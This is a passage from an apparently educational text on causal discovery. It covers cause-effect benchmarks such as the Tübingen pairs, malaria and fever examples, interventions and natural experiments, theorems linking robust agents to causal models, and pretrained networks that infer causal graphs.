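Brogueira and Figueiredo also found that existing methods make little use of the cause's distribution. They examined four methods that add the complexity of the cause to that of the mechanism. On real pairs of variables, the cause part alone had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.56, close to guessing, while the full methods had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81. These methods therefore succeed mainly by comparing how well a simple curve fits in each direction.

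### The Tübingen pairs

Most such tests take their real data from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which Mooij and colleagues assembled. Each pair consists of measurements of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, for which expert knowledge makes clear which one causes the other. The 2014 version had 100 pairs from 37 datasets, and the collection now has 108 pairs. According to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), it is still the only widely accepted real-world collection for this problem.

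Some pairs are nearly duplicates, such as an abalone's age with its total weight and its age with its shell weight. Mooij and colleagues therefore counted every dataset equally, however many pairs it contained. Weighted this way, the original additive noise method was right for 63 per cent of pairs, with a margin of error of 10 points. Flipping a coin for 37 independent pairs would get 50 per cent right, give or take about 8 points. Because they had compared 37 variants of the methods, they calculated that even 65 per cent would have been significant only with about 120 independent pairs. They concluded that the collection was too small to show that any of the methods worked.

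IGCI scored lower here than in earlier studies, which had reported accuracies of around 80 per cent, and its scores depended on details that should be irrelevant. Adding noise a billionth the size of the data's natural variation reduced the accuracy of two of the original versions to chance, apparently because it broke up repeated values caused by rounding. One of the best versions chose as the cause whichever variable had the larger standard deviation relative to its range. It did well on the Tübingen pairs but not on simulated data, so its success may reflect the kinds of variables people had put into the collection.

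More recent scores are somewhat higher, but they also depend on who runs the test. In *One Ruler*, a preliminary working paper, Stienstra (2026) ran several untuned methods on the pairs and required an answer every time. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) compared methods including their own neural network, which was trained on simulated data.

| Method | Tested by | Weighted accuracy |
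|---|---|---|
| SLOPE (shortest description) | Stienstra | 77.2% |
| File compressor | Stienstra | 74.7% |
| RECI (smallest prediction error) | Stienstra | 70.7% |
| RECI | Blöbaum and colleagues | 63.7% |
| SLOPPY (specialised for pairs) | Blöbaum and colleagues | 69.8% |
| FoundCause (neural network) | Blöbaum and colleagues | 68.4% |
| A version of LiNGAM | Blöbaum and colleagues | 49.8% |

RECI's two scores differ by seven points, which is about the spread among most of the methods. SLOPE's published accuracy was 82.4 per cent, and Stienstra attributes the gap to the original researchers leaving out pairs on which the method made no decision. FoundCause was right on 78 of the 102 pairs, or 76.5 per cent, but the pairs it got wrong had larger weights.

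The file compressor is an ordinary program for shrinking files. Stienstra sorted each dataset by one variable, listed the differences between successive values of the other, and compressed the list. If X causes Y, sorting by X should give a smoother list that compresses better. The method's accuracy has a 95 per cent interval of 63 to 85 per cent, so it can't be distinguished from that of the specialised methods above or below it.

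LiNGAM's score suggests that straight lines with non-normal noise describe these pairs poorly. But methods that allow for curves need relationships that are curved enough. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports 66.3 per cent for one version of a method and 54.1 per cent for another, and notes that the undecided pairs tended to have straight-line relationships.

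Together, the results make it likely that shape contains some information about causal direction. But the best methods get about a quarter of the pairs wrong, even though experts selected pairs in which one variable was known to cause the other.

### Hidden causes and measurement error

In medicine, the direction of an effect is often clearer than whether the effect exists. Mooij and colleagues point out that epidemiologists typically know which variable could cause the other, and want to know whether a hidden common cause explains the association. Methods for pairs of variables generally assume that it doesn't.

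A hidden common cause makes the noise terms depend on each other. If X = H + noise and Y = H + noise, and neither H nor the noise is normally distributed, the residuals depend on the predictor whichever variable is treated as the cause. A method that can return "neither" could therefore flag the problem, but one that must return a direction will report an effect that doesn't exist. In Stienstra's simulation of 500 pairs with only a hidden common cause, the compressor favored each direction almost equally often. Its confidence was usually much lower than for real effects, which might help to identify such cases, but SLOPE's confidence was not.

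Finding hidden causes among many variables is also hard. Blöbaum and colleagues hid some of the variables in 14 benchmark datasets and tested whether three methods, including FCI, could identify the pairs of variables that shared a hidden cause. The best average score was 0.09 on a scale where 1 means finding every such pair without false alarms.

Measurement error can reverse the answer. Suppose the true parasite load determines temperature exactly, but the laboratory's count is inaccurate:

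temperature = 36 + true load
measured load = true load + error

Substituting one equation into the other gives measured load = (temperature − 36) + error, which is exactly an additive noise model with temperature as the cause. If the distributions aren't normal, the method will identify temperature as the cause of load, and data from more patients will only strengthen that result. If temperature also has noise with the same distribution as the laboratory's error, the two variables are interchangeable apart from the constant 36, and no method can determine which causes the other.

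Small errors may matter less. Mooij and colleagues added measurement noise to all their simulated data, and additive noise methods that tested the residuals for independence were still right 63 to 85 per cent of the time across the simulated and real collections.

Coarse measurements hide some of the relationship's shape. When one of the variables in a Tübingen pair had only 15 to 50 different values, Stienstra's compressor gave the right causal direction 42 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent when both had more. Long runs of identical values compress well whichever variable is the cause. Some studies leave out variables with only two values, as *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) does in its tests on the Tübingen pairs.

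### Two yes-or-no variables

When fever and malaria are recorded only as yes or no, their relationship has no shape to test. An arrow in either direction can reproduce the whole table, as models A and B did with the clinic records.

To break the tie, the analyst could assume a simpler mechanism. The yes-or-no counterpart of additive noise is that the effect copies the cause, except that chance sometimes flips the answer, equally often in both directions. The rainy-season counts from Burkina Faso give the following result:

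| Assumed direction | Flips when the cause is absent | Flips when the cause is present | Does one flip rate fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria → fever | 31% | 43% | No |
| Fever → malaria | 37% | 36% | Yes |

With almost 3,000 patients, sampling error could easily explain a one-point difference but not a twelve-point one. The procedure would therefore indicate with great confidence that fever causes malaria. On dry-season data, it would reject both causal directions.

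The assumption that the two rates are equal is wrong for malaria. Infected people without a fever are usually protected by immunity, while uninfected people with a fever have some other illness, so there is no reason to expect equal rates. The more realistic rule given at the start, that fever occurs if malaria or another illness is strong enough to cause it, fits the data. But the same rule with fever and malaria swapped also fits, because either version can reproduce any table with a positive association.

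A single table of this kind therefore measures the association and puts bounds on the effect an intervention could have, but it doesn't show whether malaria causes fever or the reverse, or rule out a hidden common cause. Tables from two seasons contain more information. In Burkina Faso, fever rates among infected and uninfected patients changed much less between seasons than infection rates among patients with and without fever did. This favours malaria as the cause of fever but doesn't exclude a common cause.

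Using parasite counts and exact temperatures would restore some of the shape. However, the methods for pairs of variables normally assume no measurement error, feedback or selection, and here the counts contain errors, fever kills parasites, and the patients all chose to come to a clinic.

### Time order

When researchers measure the same variables repeatedly, the order of events provides another asymmetry, since effects don't come before their causes. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on this in 1969. X *Granger-causes* Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y beyond what past values of Y already provide. In the simplest case, one fits

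Y today = a × (Y yesterday) + b × (X yesterday) + noise

and checks whether b differs from zero. The test can also find effects in both directions. With daily measurements, it might show parasite counts predicting the next day's temperature and temperature predicting the next day's parasite count.

But something can come before an event and help predict it without causing it. Pearl's barometer falls before a storm and improves the forecast even for someone who knows the recent weather, so it Granger-causes the storm, although pushing the needle down would not bring rain. Falling air pressure moves the needle and helps to bring on the storm, but the needle responds sooner. If the analyst also had accurate records of the air pressure, the barometer would add nothing to the forecast, so the false effect would disappear. Time order rules out the storm as the cause of the earlier reading, but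 not a common cause that nobody recorded.

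## Learning causes by intervening

To test whether a falling barometer causes storms, someone could toss a coin every morning, push the needle down if the coin lands heads, and count the storms. If storms are as common after tails as after heads, the needle doesn't cause them. Air pressure normally links the needle to the weather, but here the coin toss determines the needle's position, which removes that link.

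### What a coin toss does to a graph

The three models in the table below fit the rainy-season counts from Burkina Faso equally well. Suppose researchers could decide by coin toss who gets infected and, in a separate experiment, who gets a fever. The models then predict different results:

| Model | Feverish, when a coin decides infection | Infected, when a coin decides fever |
|---|---|---|
| A: infection causes fever | 57% of the infected, 31% of the others | 49% of both groups |
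| B: fever causes infection | 44% of both groups | 64% of the feverish, 37% of the others |
| C: a hidden cause produces both | 44% of both groups | 49% of both groups |

In the first experiment, the coin replaces the mechanism that normally determines infection. This removes every arrow into infection, including any from a hidden cause. If infected people still have more fevers than uninfected people, infection must cause fever. If they don't, the second experiment can distinguish model B from model C.

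An intervention can still mislead if whoever chooses it looks at the patient first. In the invented population where doctors prescribed a drug according to blood pressure, the drug seemed to save lives although it killed more people than it saved. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, natural resistance to the disease would have been equally common in the treated and untreated groups, and comparing their survival would have shown the drug's effect. Nobody would have needed to know how doctors usually chose their patients, because randomisation balances even causes that nobody has measured or thought of.

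The balance is only approximate in any one trial. About 24 per cent of those patients have high blood pressure. With 100 patients in each group, the percentage with high blood pressure would typically differ between the groups by about six points by chance. With 10,000 in each group, it would differ by about 0.6 points. Unlike confounding, this imbalance shrinks as the trial grows, and the usual margins of error allow for it.

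### When doctors gave patients malaria

Doctors have carried out do(M = 1) on people, at first as a treatment. The Austrian psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg had noticed that patients with neurosyphilis, a late stage of syphilis that attacks the brain, sometimes improved after a feverish illness. He injected such patients with blood from people who had malaria, hoping the resulting fever would help, and later ended the infection with an antimalarial drug. He published his first results in 1919 and won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1927.

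Wolff, Kainz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and Parasitological Characteristics of Plasmodium vivax Malaria in Malaria-Naïve Patients*, analysed records from the Vienna General Hospital, where doctors continued the practice until the late 1960s. The doctors used *Plasmodium vivax*, a less dangerous species than *P. falciparum*. Of 147 patients with schizophrenia, complete temperature records and no known history of malaria, 139 developed a fever. It began about seven days after the injection on average, 6.6 days if the injection was into a vein and 9.1 if it was into a muscle. After five or six peaks of fever, doctors gave quinine, usually with a second drug.

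These patients had no randomised comparison group, but it is hard to think of a hidden cause that would bring on a fever a week after an injection and delay it by two and a half days when the injection went into a muscle. The count of 139 may be slightly too high, because doctors gave 15 of the patients a typhoid vaccine to provoke a fever when the malaria injection alone had not. Without those patients, it could be as low as 124, or 84 per cent.

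Even that is far above the 57 per cent of infected patients who had a fever in Burkina Faso's rainy season. The Viennese patients had no immunity, they had a different parasite, and doctors took their temperature for weeks instead of once. An experiment measures an effect in the people who took part, and the same intervention can have a different effect elsewhere.

The records are much less informative about whether the fever helped. Supporters of the treatment estimated that it cured a third of neurosyphilis patients and improved another third (Heiss, 2025, *In the shadow of the “psychopharmacological revolution”*). Those numbers don't show how many would have improved without it. Later, doctors often gave penicillin as well, and disagreed about whether the combination worked better than penicillin alone.

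The harm is clearer. Wolff and colleagues cite death rates of 4 to 20 per cent for malaria therapy in neurosyphilis. Heiss counted 869 cases in Vienna between 1951 and 1968, when penicillin was already available. Of the 772 patients with one of the hospital's five main diagnoses for such treatments, 609 did not have neurosyphilis. They had diagnoses such as schizophrenia, depression or intellectual disability, and doctors hoped that the stress of the illness would somehow improve their condition. Some were teenagers. The parasites survived only if doctors kept passing infected blood from one patient to the next, and staff described some patients in the hospital's files as "hosts" for the strain. Heiss could not establish whether doctors infected anyone for that purpose alone. But they exposed hundreds of people to a dangerous disease without good evidence that it would help, at a time when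 other hospitals were treating the same conditions with new drugs.

By the end of 1946, researchers in the United States had infected about 500 prisoners with malaria to test drugs for soldiers (Yap, McCall and Sauerwein, 2019, *Fast and fierce versus slow and smooth*). In modern studies, researchers infect healthy volunteers through mosquito bites or injections, and treat them as soon as a blood test detects parasites or on a fixed day about a week after infection. Yap and colleagues count 84 such trials from 1986 to 2019. Most volunteers have mild or moderate symptoms, but a few become severely ill.

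These trials mainly test vaccines and drugs. They can be small because normally every volunteer without previous exposure to malaria becomes infected. If six vaccinated volunteers all stay free of parasites, the vaccine almost certainly protected them. In a village where one person in five catches malaria each season, a group of six would all escape infection about a quarter of the time even without a vaccine.

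### How many experiments a graph needs

Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out in the mid-2000s how many experiments it takes to find all the arrows among N variables. They assumed that researchers can randomise any variable, that each experiment has enough data for perfect independence tests, that faithfulness holds, and that there are no loops, hidden common causes or selection.

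If each experiment randomises only one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough for N variables when N is greater than two. All N − 1 are needed in the worst case, where every pair of variables is linked and passive data therefore give no directions. To find the direction of the arrow between two variables, researchers have to randomise one and leave the other alone. If they randomise neither, the direction stays unknown, so at most one variable can go without its own experiment.

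Randomising several variables at once, each with its own coin, needs far fewer experiments. Eight variables, A to H, take seven experiments one at a time but only four this way:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | A, C, E, G |
| 4 | None |

For every pair of variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one and not the other. For example, experiment 2 randomises both B and F, but experiment 1 randomises B and not F, so it shows whether B affects F. The fourth experiment is plain observation and shows which pairs are linked. It is also needed to find what causes A, because the other three experiments all randomise A.

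For N variables, about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case that many are necessary. For 1,000 variables, this means 10 experiments instead of 999.

Most graphs are easier than the worst case. In the village survey of exposure, malaria, fever, influenza and clinic visits, the PC algorithm could orient every arrow except the one between exposure and malaria. One experiment, such as protecting randomly chosen villagers from mosquitoes, would determine that arrow's direction. In medicine, the number of experiments matters less than the fact that researchers cannot ethically randomise most of the variables. Biologists studying cells have more freedom because they can switch genes on and off.

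The assumption of no hidden common causes matters less for experiments than for passive data. Randomising a variable removes the influence of all its usual causes, including hidden ones, so N experiments, each randomising one of the N variables, still show which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. They may not show which pairs of variables share a hidden cause.

### Soft interventions and unknown targets

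*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) distinguishes *hard* interventions, which fix a variable at a chosen value, from *soft* ones, which change the mechanism that produces the variable. Many interventions are soft. For example, if bed nets halve the risk of infection for people exposed to mosquitoes, exposure still causes malaria, but less often. Soft interventions can also reveal the direction of causation. If malaria causes fever, villages that receive nets by lottery should have fewer fevers than villages that don't.

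A difference between domains can act as a soft intervention that nobody planned. The change from rainy to dry season in Burkina Faso reduced the number of mosquitoes and so the share of people infected. An analyst who sees only the two tables of malaria and fever doesn't know this, so for her the intervention has an *unknown target*. She can still ask which causal direction requires the smaller change in mechanisms:

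| Assumed direction | Share with the cause | Share with the effect, if the cause is present | Share with the effect, if the cause is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria → fever | 49% → 18% | 57% → 47% | 31% → 36% |
| Fever → malaria | 44% → 38% | 64% → 22% | 37% → 15% |

The last two numbers in the first row changed, so the season affected more than how many people were infected. A method that required one mechanism to stay exactly the same would therefore reject both directions. But most of the change in the first row is in one number, and the row's three changes add up to about 47 percentage points, compared with 70 in the second row.

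A related idea is to train one model for each possible causal direction and see which adapts faster to data from a new domain. The correct model should adapt faster because it should need to update only the mechanism that changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the correct model has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause, but when the intervention is on the effect, the wrong model sometimes adapts faster. Adaptation speed is therefore a reliable clue to the causal direction only if we already have some idea of what changed.

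Differences between domains also aren't randomized. A change of season can alter mosquitoes, food supplies and the reasons people visit a clinic all at once. For this reason, invariant causal prediction, which also uses domains as unplanned interventions, requires the mechanism that produces the target to stay the same across domains.

### Sickle-cell trait as a natural experiment

Nature sometimes assigns a trait almost at random. A person with sickle-cell trait has inherited one normal and one sickle copy of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. If one parent has the trait and the other has two normal copies, each child has an even chance of inheriting it, whatever the family's income or the number of bed nets in the house. The trait protects against malaria. In *The indirect health effects of malaria estimated from health advantages of the sickle cell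 trait*, Uyoga, Macharia and colleagues (2019) compared children admitted to a hospital in Kilifi, Kenya, with children living nearby. The odds of having the trait were 74 per cent lower among those admitted with malaria.

Researchers can use this lottery to test whether malaria makes children more vulnerable to bacteraemia, a bacterial infection of the blood, as doctors had long suspected. The association alone is weak evidence, since poor nutrition or a weak immune system could contribute to both diseases. But if malaria causes bacteraemia, children with the trait should have less bacteraemia as well as less malaria.

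The size of the effect follows from a division:

effect of malaria = (difference in bacteraemia) / (difference in malaria)

Both differences are between children with and without the trait. In an invented example, 1,000 children without the trait have 300 cases of malaria and 4 of bacteraemia a year, while 1,000 children with it have 100 and 2. Preventing 200 cases of malaria therefore prevented 2 of bacteraemia, so every 100 cases of malaria cause one case of bacteraemia.

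The epidemiologist Anthony Scott and colleagues applied this reasoning in Kilifi in a study that *The Lancet* published in 2011. The review *Invasive bacterial co-infection in African children with Plasmodium falciparum malaria* summarises the part that followed changes over nine years, with 1,454 children who had bacteraemia and 10,749 who served as controls. Malaria infection multiplied the rate of bacteraemia by an estimated 6.7. At the start, 29 per cent of children in the community carried parasites. The share of bacteraemia cases that would not have occurred without malaria was therefore

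0.29 × (6.69 − 1) / (1 + 0.29 × (6.69 − 1)) = 62%

The review describes the 62 per cent as the share of bacteraemia cases that occurred in children who had malaria, but on these numbers that share would be 73 per cent. The 62 per cent is lower because some infected children would have had bacteraemia anyway.

The estimate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.3 to 34 for the rate ratio and from 8 to 91 per cent for the attributable share. The data are good evidence that malaria causes some bacteraemia, but they don't establish that it caused most of it.

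The calculation also assumes that the trait affects bacteraemia only through malaria. This could be false if, for instance, altered red blood cells also hindered bacteria directly. Inheritance doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, just as assigning a drug by coin toss doesn't guarantee that the drug has only one effect. Ancestry could also bias the estimate, because the trait is more common in some ethnic groups, and these groups may live in different places.

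The decline of malaria in Kilifi tested whether sickle-cell trait protects against bacteria directly or by preventing malaria. Over the nine years, hospital admissions for malaria fell from 28.5 to 3.45 per 1,000 children a year, and the trait's protection against bacteraemia shrank too. A direct effect should have persisted, so this is hard to explain unless most of the protection came from preventing malaria. Genetic evidence is less decisive. *BIRC6 modifies risk of invasive bacterial infection in Kenyan children* mentions an earlier search of the whole genome that found no gene associated with bacteraemia except the sickle-cell gene, which fits an important role for malaria but also a direct effect of the trait.

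Other uses of the same trait need other assumptions. *Evidence from a natural experiment that malaria parasitemia is pathogenic* studies children in a coma who have parasites in their blood but lack the typical signs of malaria in the retina. Malaria may have caused the coma, or the parasites may have been harmless and the coma due to something else. Because the official definition of cerebral malaria requires parasites, the trait would reduce the number of recorded cases if it kept children free of parasites, even if it prevented no comas. The comparison therefore works only if the trait prevents illness without changing how often children carry parasites.

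### Whether good decisions require a causal model

Causal models help people choose actions under new conditions. Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind asked whether anything that chooses well enough under new conditions must have learned a causal model.

The theorem concerns an agent (a person or a program that makes decisions) that sees some facts about its environment and picks an option, which earns a score. *Regret* is how far the agent's average score falls below that of the best possible policy. The environment changes through *local* interventions on one or more variables. Such an intervention replaces each value of a variable with another, as when someone sets a patient's temperature to 37 °C or adds one degree to it. The agent learns which intervention has taken place, and the intervention may be random. The theorem is that if the agent has zero regret under all such interventions,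 its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the score.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor has to guess whether a patient has malaria and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in the invented exposure figures, 60 per cent of people exposed to infectious mosquitoes are infected and 10 per cent of the others. An observer who doesn't know these figures describes an imaginary patient. With probability q, somebody has protected the patient from mosquitoes. Otherwise, somebody has deliberately infected the patient. The chance of infection is

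0.10 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

The doctor should answer "malaria" if this is above one half, so a perfect doctor changes her answer when q reaches 0.56. The observer can calculate the 10 per cent from that value. A similar series of questions concerns patients whom somebody has either exposed to mosquitoes or kept free of infection. Here the doctor changes her answer at 0.83, from which the observer can calculate the 60 per cent. Since the two percentages differ, the observer can conclude, without seeing any patients, that exposure causes malaria.

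A doctor whose regret is never above 0.02 could switch anywhere between 0.54 and 0.57, which would give an estimate of 8 to 12 per cent instead of exactly 10. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors in the estimates grow in proportion to it, though arrows with very weak effects may go undetected. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

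The theorem has several further conditions:

- The environment has no loops, and the variables under consideration include every common cause, although the agent needn't observe them all.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect its score. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a treatment doesn't.
- No single policy is best under every shift. Otherwise, an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
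- The probabilities are not one of a set of exceptions with measure zero, such as a case where changing a variable affects only the spread of the score and never its average.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose decisions do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves objects in a factory. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, describes a method that requires the observer to know in advance which variables enter the score and which are closely connected to the decision. The method doesn't recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision directly affects.

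Other extensions concern new goals instead of new environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) deals with agents that can achieve many goals, including some that require several steps, in a fixed environment. One can work out from such an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. An agent that only looks one step ahead need not have learned these probabilities. Adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

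*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, though random choices reveal the environment less accurately. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) applies the same approach to what an agent must keep in memory.

One objection is that real agents aren't told which intervention has occurred and have to work it out from what they see. It appears in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* on the forum LessWrong, where one of the paper's authors replied that adapting without being told is strictly harder. An agent that could do it would do just as well if told, so the theorem applies to it too. That is correct, but many shifts leave no trace that an agent can observe before it has to act. Without being told, no agent could have low regret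 under all of them, so the theorem would not apply to any agent in that position.

The summary also includes an objection to the term "world model". The theorem is about what an observer can reconstruct from an agent's behaviour, using variables the observer has chosen. It doesn't show that the agent stores anything like a causal graph or consults one when it decides. Richens and Everitt formally state only the weaker claim that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model.

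The theorem's most important limit is the number of shifts the agent must be robust to. These include setting any variable, even a hidden one, to any value, alone or in any combination, whereas real systems face a few kinds of change. The theorem is therefore compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using every feature did at least as well as causal predictors in new domains, because those models only had to handle differences such as those between one group of patients and another. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

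The theorem also doesn't remove the need for causal information. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts.

### Finding the variables in raw data

So far, someone has always chosen the variables. But raw measurements, such as the pixels in a camera image, often aren't causal variables themselves. *Causal representation learning* tries to find the causal variables in such measurements and the arrows between them.

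Observation alone can't do this in general. Suppose that two brightness readings from a photograph of a blood sample depend on the number of parasites and the strength of the stain that makes them visible:

reading 1 = parasites + stain
reading 2 = parasites − stain

If parasites and stain are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, so are the two readings. An analyst who has only the readings can't tell whether the hidden variables are parasites and stain, the readings themselves, or any of infinitely many other mixtures. Independent component analysis, the method behind LiNGAM, solves this problem when the hidden variables are not normal and the mixing is a weighted sum. But pixels usually depend on their causes in more complicated ways. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can take any nonlinear form, infinitely many sets of independent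 variables will always explain the data. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for neural networks meant to separate the factors behind an image.

An intervention on a hidden variable can distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well. Suppose the analyst also has photographs from patients whose parasites a drug has eliminated. These patients' two readings always add up to zero, but other patients' readings don't. The sum of the readings must therefore measure parasites. The analyst needs to know only that something differs between the two sets of photographs, not that it was the parasites.

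In 2023, Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the variables and their graph, if the variables affect each other and the measurements through weighted sums. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the same data. The same year, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that two different hard interventions on each hidden variable are enough for much more general relationships. In both cases, the variables' names and units can't be learned from the data, so someone still has to recognise that one of the variables is the number of parasites.

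Some researchers use the term "causal representation learning" for the more modest aim of finding features that predict well across domains. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, point out that the right kind of stability depends on the causal structure. If a disease causes the features, as with symptoms, patients with the same diagnosis should have similar features in every hospital. If the features cause the disease, patients with the same features should have the same risk everywhere. Forcing a model to satisfy the wrong condition can make it discard useful information. Their method tries three conditions and gives most weight to the one that a model can satisfy while still predicting well. They report that it did better on coloured digits than methods with a fixed condition, and had the highest accuracy on three collections from the DomainBed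 benchmark. But the method chooses among only three structures, needs domains that differ in several ways, and doesn't recover the hidden variables.

Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge tested the more ambitious aim in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025). They used a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The hidden variables were the light's settings and the filters' angles, which the researchers controlled and therefore knew exactly. They built the experiment to satisfy the field's core assumptions and chose methods that represented different approaches.

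None of the methods recovered the hidden variables. To find out why, the researchers replaced the real photographs with simpler simulated data, and most of the methods still failed. Some also depended on assumptions about how the hidden variables produce an image that did not hold for the real camera. The identification theorems may all be correct, since they describe what unlimited data would determine, not whether a particular program will find it. But the methods are not ready to find the causes of disease in an X-ray if they can't recover the settings of a lamp and two filters.

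## What pretrained networks and language models learn about causes

To infer causes from data, a researcher normally has to choose assumptions, such as straight-line effects or the absence of hidden causes. In 2015, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed training a program on many datasets with known causes, which they hoped would greatly reduce the need for such choices. Networks trained this way now output whole causal graphs or the sizes of effects. Language models instead learn from what people have written about causes.

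### Training on simulated causes

Few real datasets come with a known causal graph, so researchers simulate them. To train a network that outputs graphs, they repeat four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph at random, with a function and a noise distribution for each variable.
2. Run this model to produce a dataset, such as 1,000 imaginary patients.
3. Give the network the dataset without the graph, and have it output a probability for every possible arrow.
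4. Adjust the numbers inside the network so that the true arrows would have received higher probabilities.

When training ends, the researchers fix those numbers. A user can then enter a real table and get a graph, usually within seconds and without further training.

Step 4 minimises the average of −log q(G | D), where D is a dataset, G is the graph that produced it, and q(G | D) is the probability that the network gives to that graph. The average is lowest when q follows Bayes' rule:

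P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / Σ P(D | G′) × P(G′)

The sum runs over all graphs G′. Every probability on the right comes from the simulator. P(G) is how often it draws the graph G, and P(D | G) is how likely its functions and noise are to produce the data D when the graph is G. A perfectly trained network's output therefore shows which graphs would most often have produced such data in the simulator, even if the real world works differently.

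The rainy-season records from Burkina Faso show how much a network's answer can depend on the simulator used to train it. Suppose the simulator draws malaria → fever and fever → malaria equally often, and picks every probability evenly between 0 and 1. After seeing all 2,986 records, a perfect network would give malaria → fever a probability of 49.7 per cent, almost unchanged from the 50 per cent it started with. Suppose instead that the simulator only generates models in which the effect copies the cause, apart from random flips that are equally likely whether the cause is present or absent. From the same records, a perfect network would then give odds of about 600 million to one in favour of fever causing malaria.

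In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) tested CSIvA, a transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models. They trained versions of it, each on 15,000 simulated pairs of variables with 1,500 rows per pair. Most versions made few mistakes on new data like their training data. On types of function missing from the training data, they did about as well as a coin toss. With new types of noise, the results were unreliable and hard to predict.

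Mixing several types of function in the training data reduced the error rate on straight-line and curved relationships from about 50 to about 20 per cent. A varied simulator therefore works better than a narrow one, but someone still has to decide what to put into it. Montagna and colleagues conclude that CSIvA did not fulfil Lopez-Paz's hope, because the assumptions had only moved from the algorithm into the training data.

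### When the data fit both directions

Montagna and colleagues also used the earlier example with Gumbel noise, where a straight line from X to Y and a curve from Y to X fit the same data. A network trained only on the straight-line version learned to give the right direction, but one trained on equal numbers of both versions did no better than chance. None of their networks beat chance on straight lines with normally distributed noise, where no method can find the direction.

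In such cases a network should assign each direction a probability of 50 per cent. If a program shows only the more probable arrow, its user can't tell a near-tie from a firm conclusion. The 50 per cent also depends on the simulator. If it had generated X → Y nine times as often as Y → X, the correct output for the same data would be 90 per cent for X → Y.

Reporting a single number for an effect is also misleading. Suppose the clinic table has three equally likely explanations: infection causes fever, fever causes infection, or a hidden factor causes both. Under the first, infection raises the risk of fever by 26 percentage points. Under the other two, it has no effect. The average is about 9 points, which is wrong under all three explanations. Reporting a one-third chance of 26 points and a two-thirds chance of zero would be more useful.

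### Networks that output whole graphs

FoundCause, the network that Blöbaum and colleagues tested on the Tübingen pairs, can also handle more than two variables. It has about 139 million adjustable numbers and was trained on simulated datasets with 2 to 50 variables. Besides the raw data, it receives 45 statistics about each pair of variables, including correlations and the kinds of asymmetry that older methods use to tell cause from effect. One part estimates whether two variables are linked, and another estimates the direction of the link. A further step checks groups of three variables for chains and colliders.

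Blöbaum and colleagues compared FoundCause with 18 other methods on 14 benchmark datasets. Eight contain simulated data, mostly based on graphs from fields such as medicine and genetics. The table gives averages for some methods. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. The last column is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph, divided by the number of variables.

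| Method | Type | F1 | Corrections per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | Pretrained network | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained network | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| CauScale | Pretrained network | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| GRaSP | Search by score | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| GES | Search by score | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| PC | Independence tests | 0.45 | 1.31 |

A graph with no arrows would need about 1.35 corrections per variable on these datasets, slightly fewer than the graphs GRaSP and GES produce. But this measure penalises methods that leave an edge undirected when the data don't settle its direction, as GRaSP, GES and PC do. Each such edge counts as an error, while guessing the direction of a real link adds only half an error on average.

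F1 has the opposite bias. An undirected edge counts as one right arrow and one wrong one, which scores better than guessing. On F1, FoundCause is barely ahead of GRaSP, and each has the best score on three of the 14 datasets. The best pretrained networks seem to have caught up with the older methods on these benchmarks without clearly surpassing them.

FoundCause also depends heavily on the older methods' ideas. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained it without the 45 statistics, its F1 fell to 0.17. Removing the part that looks for hidden common causes raised F1 to 0.57. That part was not very reliable. Its F1 for finding pairs with a hidden common cause was 0.30 on new data from the simulator it had trained on. On five benchmark networks with well-connected variables hidden, its F1 was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the much older FCI method.

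In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a network for large graphs. It compresses the rows of a dataset as it processes them, which saves time and memory. They trained it on graphs of up to 500 variables, and it can process up to 1,000. They report that it runs 4 to 13,000 times as fast as earlier methods. Its mean average precision was 99.6 per cent on new data like its training data and 84.4 per cent on data of other types. A score of 100 per cent means that every true arrow ranks above every false one.

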